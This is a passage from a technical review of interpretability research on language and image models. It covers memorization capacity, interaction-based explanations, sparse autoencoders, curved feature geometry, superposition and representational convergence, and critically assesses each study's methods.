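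*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) estimated that transformers can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained transformers on random strings of tokens and measured how many bits the trained network would save in compressing those strings. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the network's capacity. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

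The two figures measure different things. Random strings have no grammar to learn, and the network only has to continue each string from its beginning. The invented biographies are written in ordinary sentences, so the network uses part of its capacity to learn language, which the count of facts leaves out. The network must also retrieve the right employer from a name, and storing facts in a way that allows this may be less compact. The number of repetitions in training also affects how much the network stores. A network could therefore have a total capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter but store only 2 bits of usable fact per parameter.

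Both figures are well above the limit for a linear associative memory with random vectors. For large memories, that limit is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight, if the memory has to select the right answer from n candidates for each of n facts. Trained transformers can exceed it because they have nonlinear layers and because training can adjust their word vectors as well as the matrix between them.

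### Facts stored as geometry

Counting the bits a network stores does little to show how it arranges its facts. In a linear associative memory, each fact is a separate lookup. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that trained sequence models tend to store facts geometrically instead.

For example, a network could learn about a railway line with stations A, B, C and D from training data that contain only the neighbouring pairs A–B, B–C and C–D. An associative memory could give each station a random vector and store the three links in a weight matrix. The vectors for A and D would be no further apart than those for A and B. In a geometric memory, the vectors lie in order along a line or curve, so the distance between A and D reflects their separation on the railway, even though no training example contains both.

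The circular arrangement of calendar months depends on redundancy in ordinary text, but geometry also appears when a model stores bare facts, which have no such redundancy. A shortage of storage space does not seem to explain it either. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* describes cases where separate lookups would be just as compact and are easier to find. It lists other pressures that might favour geometry, such as a preference for solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, but leaves the question open.

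Capacity theorems that assume random vectors have a problem if training moves related items together, because crosstalk between facts is then no longer random noise. It could be harmful when similar items have different answers, and useful when a question requires several facts in a row.

### Why the results may not carry over

Text has no known list of hidden states, so researchers cannot check a large language model's belief states in the same way. Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai's team expects a full set of belief states for language to need more dimensions than any layer has, so a model would have to compress it.

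The later work on separate processes suggests that a network could compress its representation by tracking each process separately. Twenty independent three-state processes would then need only 40 dimensions, instead of the about 3.5 billion needed to track every combination. This would help a great deal if language consisted of nearly independent parts, but topic, grammar, tone and the speaker's intentions all depend on one another. Nobody has measured how much information a model would lose by treating them separately.

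*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It then groups these directions and looks for groups whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The method worked on a small transformer with known belief states, and it found 13 promising groups in Gemma.

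A triangle alone is weak evidence, because several unrelated features can happen to cover a triangular region. If the position within the triangle represents a belief, it should predict something better than any single feature in the group does. Position was clearly the better predictor near the corners in three of the 13 groups, and in the interior in four. The paper calls this preliminary evidence.

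## Interactions measured in image and language models

Researchers judge the interactions found in widely used image classifiers and language models indirectly, because nobody built known rules into these networks to check against. They look at how few interactions are needed to reproduce a network's outputs and whether the same interactions appear for other inputs and in other networks.

### A hundred effects for 1,024 outputs

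In August 2026, Quanshi Zhang's group published measurements from four classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies 3D point clouds. The language models were Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and several distillations of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs). Each photograph or sentence had ten input variables, and each point cloud had nine.

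An average of 10.2 to 79.1 effects were salient, depending on the network, out of up to 2,048 possible effects. The number stayed fairly stable from the smallest networks to the largest. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity is intrinsic to what a network learns and not a by-product of its size.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the 100 strongest effects for each input, added a constant to make up for the rest, and compared the predictions with the network's outputs on the masked states. The R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.997. They had fitted the effects to these same states, because the method needs the outputs on all 1,024 and leaves none for a separate test. The score therefore shows how well 100 effects compress the outputs, but not how well they predict new ones.

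If the 1,024 outputs were normally distributed random numbers, the 100 largest parity terms would account for only about 43 per cent of their variance, so such compression is not automatic. But R² does not measure how much the interactions between variables matter, because if every word added its own fixed amount to the score, ten single-word effects would be enough for an R² of 1.

### The same interactions in other faces and motorbikes

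To check whether interactions recur in similar inputs, Zhang and colleagues annotated matching parts instead of using a grid of patches, because the same patch can contain an ear in one photograph and grass in another. They divided 50 photographs of people with glasses, from the CelebA dataset, into nine facial parts such as the nose and the left eye, and 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet dataset into nine parts such as the seat and the front wheel. For each dataset, they compiled a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, these dictionaries covered 83.0 per cent of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7 per cent of those in a motorbike.

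The measured figures are well above what chance would produce. Nine variables form 511 non-empty sets, so there are 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions, and 100 entries picked at random would cover about 10 per cent. If an AND and an OR of the same parts counted as one entry, the figure would be 20 per cent. The real dictionary has an advantage over a random one because it contains the interactions that recurred most in the same inputs. If each input had 40 salient interactions picked at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 23 per cent for the faces and 19 per cent for the motorbikes.

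However, random picks are a weak baseline if salient interactions tend to have low orders. Only 90 of the 1,022 interactions involve one or two parts, so a dictionary of 100 could hold them all. A network that used only these interactions would score 100 per cent even if every face triggered a few different pairs. A comparison with random interactions of the same orders would show whether the network reuses a stable set of patterns or just tends to use small interactions.

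In their 2023 tests, Li and Zhang took interactions that were salient in several inputs of one category and measured how often they pushed the score in the same direction. They gave frequent interactions more weight, which limits the influence of rare ones that agree by luck. The average was usually above 80 per cent, where an even split would give 50. A preference for small interactions would not explain this agreement.

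Li and Zhang also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Between 50 and 95 per cent of one network's salient interactions were salient in the other too, and the strongest were the most likely to match. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5 per cent.

### A second network as the yardstick

A recurring interaction may still reflect a quirk of the training images. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training set in half and trained a VGG-16 network on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second network, with the same sign, for the same photograph. The second network was not trained on the first one's images, so it cannot have learned patterns that occur only in them.

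By this measure, more than 70 per cent of the strength of first-order interactions was generalisable, compared with 32.75 per cent for sixth-order interactions. The share was higher for positive effects (42.7 per cent) than for negative ones (31.6 per cent). Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple interactions generalise better than complex ones.

The agreement between the two networks at each order should be compared with what chance would produce. There are only ten single patches, and both networks probably respond to most of them, so nearly all the single-patch effects could involve the same patches, and half would agree in sign by luck. At order six there are 420 possible interactions. If the second network had 20 of them, a random interaction from the first would match one in both variables and sign about 2 per cent of the time. Relative to chance, the agreement at order six is more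 impressive, even though two thirds of the strength at that order appears in only one of the networks.

The measure can also misclassify interactions. If dogs tend to stand on grass in both halves of the data, both networks can learn to rely on the grass, and the interaction will count as generalisable. A sound pattern will count as non-generalisable if only one network happened to learn it.

### Interactions shared between language models

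In June 2026, Lou and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 16 language models, including six Qwen models, three LLaMA models, Gemma, Falcon and BERT. They called an interaction shared if it was salient in both models on the same prompt and had the same sign, even if its strength differed. They used 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and treated ten meaningful words in each sentence as the variables. For each pair of models, they explained the score of the next token that ranked best in the two models' combined predictions.

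The shared interactions numbered between 2 and 22. They had lower orders than the rest and cancelled less. If each model had 80 salient interactions picked at random from the 2,046 possible ones, about three would coincide, and one or two of those would agree in sign. A count of 22 is far above this chance level, but a count of 2 is not.

Lou and colleagues measured the importance of shared interactions by

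κ = |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_other|)

where v_shared is the sum of the shared effects and v_other is the sum of the model's remaining effects. Among the more advanced models, κ ranged from 61 to 77 per cent. They describe this as more than two thirds of the prediction score, although the lowest values fall short of that. Older or weaker models such as BERT, RoBERTa and Falcon-7B had lower values, and the researchers suggest that language models converge on common patterns as they improve.

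This measure exaggerates the role of shared interactions because it adds up the effects before taking absolute values. If the shared effects add up to 3, and the other positive and negative effects add up to +10 and −9, then κ is 3/4, although the shared effects make up only 3/22, or 14 per cent, of the total strength. Any long list of effects with mixed signs will tend to cancel. The choice of token also favours agreement, since both models rank it highly. Differences in training also confound the comparison between older and newer models, because BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text.

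Interactions can also show what a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" during distillation. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the strongest tenth of the interactions in each model. The overlap was 20 to 22 per cent before distillation and 21 to 32 per cent afterwards, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. The gain is modest, perhaps because distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher on complete prompts but does not constrain how it responds to masked ones. Distillation also made the students' interactions sparser. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty on complex interactions, the students' scores improved in most settings, which is some evidence that many of those interactions were not useful.

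### Hundreds of variables and new masks

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has independently developed methods that handle hundreds of variables, and evaluates them on masks not used for fitting.

| Study | Variables per input | Terms | Masked states used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 or 10 | AND and OR | The same 512 or 1,024 as for fitting |
| Kang and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 | Parity | 10,000 random test masks |
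| Butler and colleagues | About 60 to 512 | Parity | 1,000 random test masks |

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds the large parity terms without trying every combination. It runs the network on masks arranged so that a simple calculation gives the sum of each of many groups of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. To identify its term, SPEX switches certain words in every mask, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden. This reverses the coefficient's sign if the term contains an odd number of the switched words. Repeating the step with other words produces a string of plus and minus signs that identifies the term. An error-correcting code, like those used in digital communication, allows SPEX to identify the term even when smaller coefficients change some of the signs. For 100 variables and terms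 of up to five variables, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the network. ProxySPEX, the tree-based method of Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many for the same accuracy.

A 256-word film review has about 10^77 masked states, so almost no test mask will have been used in the fitting, and a high score requires predicting the outputs for new masks. Both studies also compared their descriptions with simpler ones that give each variable a single fixed effect. SPEX predicted the outputs up to about 20 per cent better than the simpler descriptions, and ProxySPEX about 15 to 25 per cent better on average. The simpler descriptions stopped improving as the number of runs grew. These comparisons show that interactions matter on these tasks, which the R² of 0.997 did not establish.

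Butler and colleagues observed in results from SPEX that large parity terms are nested, meaning that a large term's subsets are usually large too. The pattern is therefore not a product of ProxySPEX's decision trees, which find nested terms easily and do badly on artificial functions that lack such terms.

The nesting also bears on whether the outputs are sparse in ANDs. If F(S) is the parity coefficient of a set S, the AND effect of a set T is

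I(T) = (−2)^{|T|} Σ_{S ⊇ T} F(S)

The sum runs over all the sets that contain T, so the AND effect of T can be nonzero only if T lies inside some set on the parity list. If the list contained every subset of its members, there would be no more ANDs than parities. Even if no set on the list contained another, the 200 or so coefficients that ProxySPEX needed would involve at most about 6,200 non-empty subsets, provided each coefficient covered no more than five variables. This is good independent support for the Shanghai group's claim of sparsity, at least for the fitted descriptions.

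Random masks hide about half the words. In a 256-word review, practically every random mask leaves between 96 and 160 words visible. A description could therefore predict the network's output on masked text well and still be wrong about the complete text. Butler and colleagues partly addressed this weakness with a removal test. They used the description to choose which words to delete from the complete text for the largest change in output, then ran the network without them. The output changed over 20 per cent more than when they chose words by their individual effects.

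Some interactions also make sense to people. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another test, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. One strong interaction that favoured the wrong answer combined both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version, which is plausible, but the interaction alone cannot establish this.

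### Masked inputs and baseline values

Both groups' results depend on how networks respond to inputs with pieces missing, which may be unlike anything in the training data. BERT learned by filling in masked words, but only about 15 per cent of the words were hidden during training, rather than half. In the motorbike experiments, Zhang and colleagues masked a wheel by moving all its points to the centre of the point cloud. PointNet's output could then reflect the dense clump this created as well as the missing wheel.

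One reply is that the results depend on what the network has learned. When Li and Zhang trained networks on partly random labels, fewer interactions recurred. Label quality should make little difference if the interactions came only from odd reactions to masking. The masked outputs therefore contain information about what the network learned, but this does not confirm any particular interaction.

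The measured interactions also depend on the baseline value. Li and Zhang used each variable's average for tabular data and most images, but zero for handwritten digits. Zero is black, the colour of the background, so masking an empty region changes nothing and the region cannot take part in any interaction. A network could use the empty space on the left of a 3 to distinguish it from an 8, and this analysis would not detect that.

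The group has tried to learn baseline values instead of fixing them. Li and Zhang describe earlier work that used interactions to find the best baselines for Shapley values. Learning the baseline makes the choice less arbitrary. But if an analyst selects a baseline because it gives sparse effects, as Ren and colleagues did, the sparsity of those effects is no longer independent evidence about the network. A better check would be to repeat the extraction with several reasonable baselines and keep only the interactions that appear with all of them.

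### Choosing the variables

Researchers also decide what counts as a variable. Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases in each sentence by hand. For photographs, they used the ten most active of 25 blocks in an early layer's activation map. They never masked the other 15 blocks, so 60 per cent of the map was intact even in the "fully masked" state.

These background variables affect the measurements. If B is the set of variables that always stay visible, the measured AND effect of a set S is

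I_measured(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ B} I(S ∪ L)

where the effects on the right are those the analyst would find by treating the background as variables too. In a longer sentence, the measured effect of "never" and "fails" would therefore include every larger interaction that joins both words to the background. An interaction among 12 words counts as order two if only two of them are variables. A study of ten words can show that the network responds to those words in a simple way, but not that it uses only simple interactions across the whole prompt. Merging words into phrases lowers the measured order for a similar reason.

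SPEX and ProxySPEX largely avoid this problem by treating every word or sentence of a text as a variable. SPEX could miss terms involving more than about five variables, but its score on new masks would be lower if those terms mattered much.

The background may also partly explain why interactions in language models are sensitive to a prompt's layout. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 language models on multiple-choice questions. They used the words of the question and options as variables, and treated the layout, such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", as background. Changing only the layout made most salient interactions switch sign or change in strength by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. High-order interactions were the least stable. For example, in a question about which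 animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models' reasoning. But if question words interact with layout words, the formula implies that a new layout will change the measured effects. The extraction method may also contribute, since Chen and colleagues obtained quite different lists from two runs on the same sentence and network. Extracting the interactions twice with the same layout would show how much of the instability comes from the method.

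### Cost and single scores

The computation needed for exact extraction doubles with every added variable, and Lou and colleagues give computing demands as a reason for leaving out larger models. The Berkeley methods make long inputs feasible but still require many model runs. In its main tests, ProxySPEX used between about 4,000 and 16,000 runs for a 256-word text, which is manageable for a small model but takes a lot of computing for a large one.

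Each extraction also explains only one number for one input. In the Shanghai group's language experiments, that number is usually the log odds of a single next token, which Lou and colleagues acknowledge may not capture how a model reasons over several steps or writes a long answer. For question answering, the Berkeley group uses the probability of the model's whole original answer, which covers more text but combines all its tokens into one value.

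Each run of a classifier gives scores for every category, so an analyst who has explained "dog" can explain "wolf" without running the network again. There is still a separate list for each category and each photograph. Combining these lists into an account of how the network represents dogs in general would first require matching the dogs' parts across photographs, as Zhang and colleagues did for faces and motorbikes.

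## Directions and curved shapes measured inside language models

The usual way to search a large language model for features as directions is to train a sparse autoencoder on its activations.

### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record one layer's activations h at every token. The autoencoder turns each h into a much longer list of strengths z and then tries to rebuild h:

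z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is its strength. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. TopK autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and discard the rest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for a 2,304-unit layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 directions active at a typical token.

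The evaluation used four common scores. Explained variance is the share of the variation in h that the reconstruction reproduces. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can guess which of 100 new passages activate a direction, using a description that another model wrote from the passages that activate it most. Sparse probing tests whether a single strength predicts a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

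Trained autoencoders do well on these tests, with an explained variance of 0.85 and an interpretability score of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. Early dictionaries included directions for DNA sequences and legal terms. A direction for legal terms shows that the activations separate legal text from other text, but a network could do this using the distinctive words in legal text, without having learned much about law.

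Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes, is better evidence. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. Moving the activations along a direction that separates late times from early ones made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and moving them the opposite way made it 1.8 hours earlier. A random direction of the same length changed the prediction by less than 0.03 hours. This supports the linear account of one property, although the model may also use other information about the time.

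### Evidence against reading the dictionary as the model's own

If an autoencoder recovered the model's own features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same directions in a different order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in another. A pair counted as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable features.

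The overlap is still far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. The overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty on z than for TopK autoencoders.

A second problem is that interpretable features also appear in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models. They fell nearly to chance only when each token's input vector was new random noise at every occurrence. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a direction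 for "lion" and a language model can describe it correctly. However, features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models remained tied to one or a few.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's scores depend on learning the right directions. In one baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This baseline scored close to the fully trained autoencoder on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72).

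This baseline is not fully random. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. With 73,728 random starting points, at least one vector can usually reach about 0.67 with a given direction, just short of the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose require for a match. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although probing was sometimes as good as before. Reconstruction and editing therefore depend on the directions, but the directions don't have to be exactly right.

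Their experiment with artificial activations is more damaging. They mixed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none, so the data contained enough information to identify the features and the other three methods failed to find them.

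When a dictionary explains 85 per cent of the variance in real activations, the remaining 15 per cent could consist of rare features missing from the dictionary, errors in the feature strengths, or structure that is not a sum of directions. The size of this remainder does not show which of these it contains, and even a small share of the variance can matter a great deal on particular inputs. The uniqueness theorem for sparse features does not apply here because it assumes an exact reconstruction.

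### Replies and the position in 2026

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface patterns.

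Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions span a similar subspace in each run, so different runs may be finding different axes for the same subspace. But that subspace has an effective dimension about 60 per cent of the layer's. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap is unavoidable. The result for stable features is more persuasive, though a feature can also be stable because the autoencoders share a bias.

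Some of the tests are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shuffled a trained decoder so that it multiplied each feature's strength by the wrong direction. The shuffled decoder still scored normally on three of six standard tests, because those three depend only on when a feature is active. The other three, including causal editing, detected the fault. A random projection scored well below the real autoencoder on all six, which is some evidence that training finds useful structure. Weak tests are a particular problem for Klindt and colleagues' framework, which relies on metrics grounded in behavioural tasks to judge whether the recovered features match human concepts.

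Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose call the dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, which seems right. A dictionary is a good source of candidate features that researchers can test by intervention, but there is little support for treating it as a complete list of what the model represents.

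### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle is not reducible because its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, so knowing one fixes the other up to its sign, and both are usually nonzero.

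To search for such features, they grouped the directions in autoencoder dictionaries by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, they found circular arrangements of weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on their measure of irreducibility. They don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but got only 8 of 49 right, barely more than guessing would give, so a model can have a circle in its activations without being able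 to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle of weekdays, as if the model represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but those for clock times were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The direction that changed the predicted hour in their steering experiment lies outside the weekday plane.

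As a sentence became more ambiguous between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed roughly in line with one of the days, so the space between the days did not represent uncertainty either. When the researchers moved activations around the circle in an early layer, the output changed in seven steps. It changed smoothly only when they intervened near the output, where earlier studies had intervened. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They acknowledge that days of the week are already discrete and that continuous concepts might behave differently.

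If they are right, the weekday circle is a weaker counterexample than it first seemed to the idea that each feature is a single direction. Elhage and colleagues' toy network arranged five one-dimensional features in a pentagon, and seven weekday features could form a heptagon in the same way. This would not explain why the days appear in calendar order, but word co-occurrence can.

### Counting characters along a curve

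Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give a better counterexample in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input tokens don't come with their lengths.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), so a probe's success shows that a quantity can be read along a direction, but not that the direction is the whole representation. Replacing the position in this six-dimensional subspace with that of another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break, so a fidelity score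 averaged over ordinary text might barely change if the subspace were missing.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve is useful. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very close spacing, whereas a curve can keep the vectors at a similar length and still separate neighbouring counts. It also makes comparison easier. Suppose that the current count and the line width are angles θ and φ on a circle. An attention head can rotate one of them by δ and take a dot product:

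cos(θ − φ + δ)

The product is largest when the count is δ short of the line width. If the model represented each quantity as a single number, the product would grow with both and not peak at any particular difference. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, which together estimate how many characters remain on the line.

Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in records of changes to computer code. As this account had predicted, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

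Gurnee and colleagues also found ten dictionary features that each cover part of the curve. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at once. The features reproduce the curve well, but they make the mechanism look more complicated than it is, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. Their initial attempts with probes failed because they did not know which quantities to look for.

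### Do curved features refute the linear hypothesis?

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire studied curved shapes inside models in a research programme on "neural geometry". Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The activations for different car positions form a curve. Steering the activations along this curve moves the car smoothly, while steering them in a straight line between two points on it can garble the image or make the car jump.

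The example clearly shows the risk of steering in a straight line, but it is weaker evidence about what the network learned. Images that differ only slightly will give similar activations in almost any network, even an untrained one, so the activations for images of a smoothly moving car should trace a curve. Every point on the curve is also close to the activations for a real image, and a well-trained model should be able to handle real images.

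Goodfire found a curve inside a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The 23 autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and none of the labels is about rhyme.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general account in which the activations are a sum of a few shapes:

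h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here m_i is a position on shape i, such as a point on the weekday circle, and f_i places that shape in the activation space. If every shape is a ray from the origin, this is the original linear hypothesis. An autoencoder can represent a curve with a few directions that span its whole subspace, or with many directions that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders use an inefficient mixture of the two. Their account explains some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained from different random seeds, since many sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well. It would also explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, because one local direction soon leads off the curve.

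Engels and colleagues separate the linear hypothesis into two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that activations are a sparse sum of features. The curve for character count refutes the strong version of the first claim, which covers every feature. None of these results contradicts the second claim, which can be extended to curved features because each curve lies in a low-dimensional subspace and its contribution is added to those of other features. Garg and colleagues' capacity bounds assume one direction per feature, but Engels and colleagues prove bounds on how many nearly perpendicular low-dimensional subspaces fit in a layer.

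The extended version of the hypothesis is also easier to satisfy, because a sum of shapes can fit any activations if the shapes have enough dimensions. The hypothesis therefore needs a limit on those dimensions or a way to predict the shapes in advance. The co-occurrence theory predicts the shapes for some concepts, such as months and years.

### Superposition and model width

Superposition may also help explain why wider models perform better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network in which some features were more common than others. They used weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, to control how much superposition occurred.

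With little superposition, a layer of width m represents roughly the m most common features and drops the rest, so the loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many unit vectors are spread evenly through m dimensions, their squared dot products average about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by 13 per cent with little superposition and by half with strong superposition.

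Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and fitted the loss as a power of the width plus a constant for the part that does not depend on model size. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so without superposition the exponent should be close to 0. The measurement is therefore strong evidence against that alternative.

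The evidence for superposition is less decisive. The squared overlaps between token vectors also fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, but overlaps between random vectors would too. The wider models were also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite a rival theory that predicts a 1/m fall in loss because a wider network averages out more independent noise, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than the task needs. Training models that differ only in width would separate the effect of width from that of depth.

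### Do different networks converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or modality, such as text and images. The evidence is that similarity scores between models tend to rise with the models' scale.

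One such score uses mutual nearest neighbours. Suppose an image model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each item, the analyst finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations and counts how many are the same. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours. Global scores, such as the commonly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

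*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. By a simple calculation, the standard linear version of CKA gives two unrelated networks with random activations of width d a score of about d/(d + n) on n items. With 1,000 items, the score is 0.2 at a width of 250 and 0.8 at a width of 4,000. Depth can also raise the score if the analyst reports the best match between any two layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

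To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded between the models, recomputed the score many times, and compared the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained significant across text and images, but agreement about the distances between them did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows up by testing shared relations and shared distances separately, both locally and globally, and its subtitle, "Structure over Geometry", suggests a conclusion in favour of relations.

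So a narrower claim still holds, roughly that capable models tend to represent the same things as similar. This regularity is real, but it does not require a shared model of reality. Two models that place dogs near other dogs and cars near other cars will share many neighbours, however differently they represent the details. Some of the agreement may also come from overlapping training data, as with the interactions that language models share.

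Comparing nearest neighbours is a poor way to test whether two models represent the same features as directions. Suppose three items have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one model, so the second is nearest to the first. If another model stretches the first axis by a factor of four, the third becomes nearest to the first. Both models contain the same two features, and a linear probe can read them equally well from either.

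## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

A short list of interactions can closely reproduce a network's outputs without necessarily describing how the network holds its knowledge. We can partly determine whether it does from the definition of an interaction.

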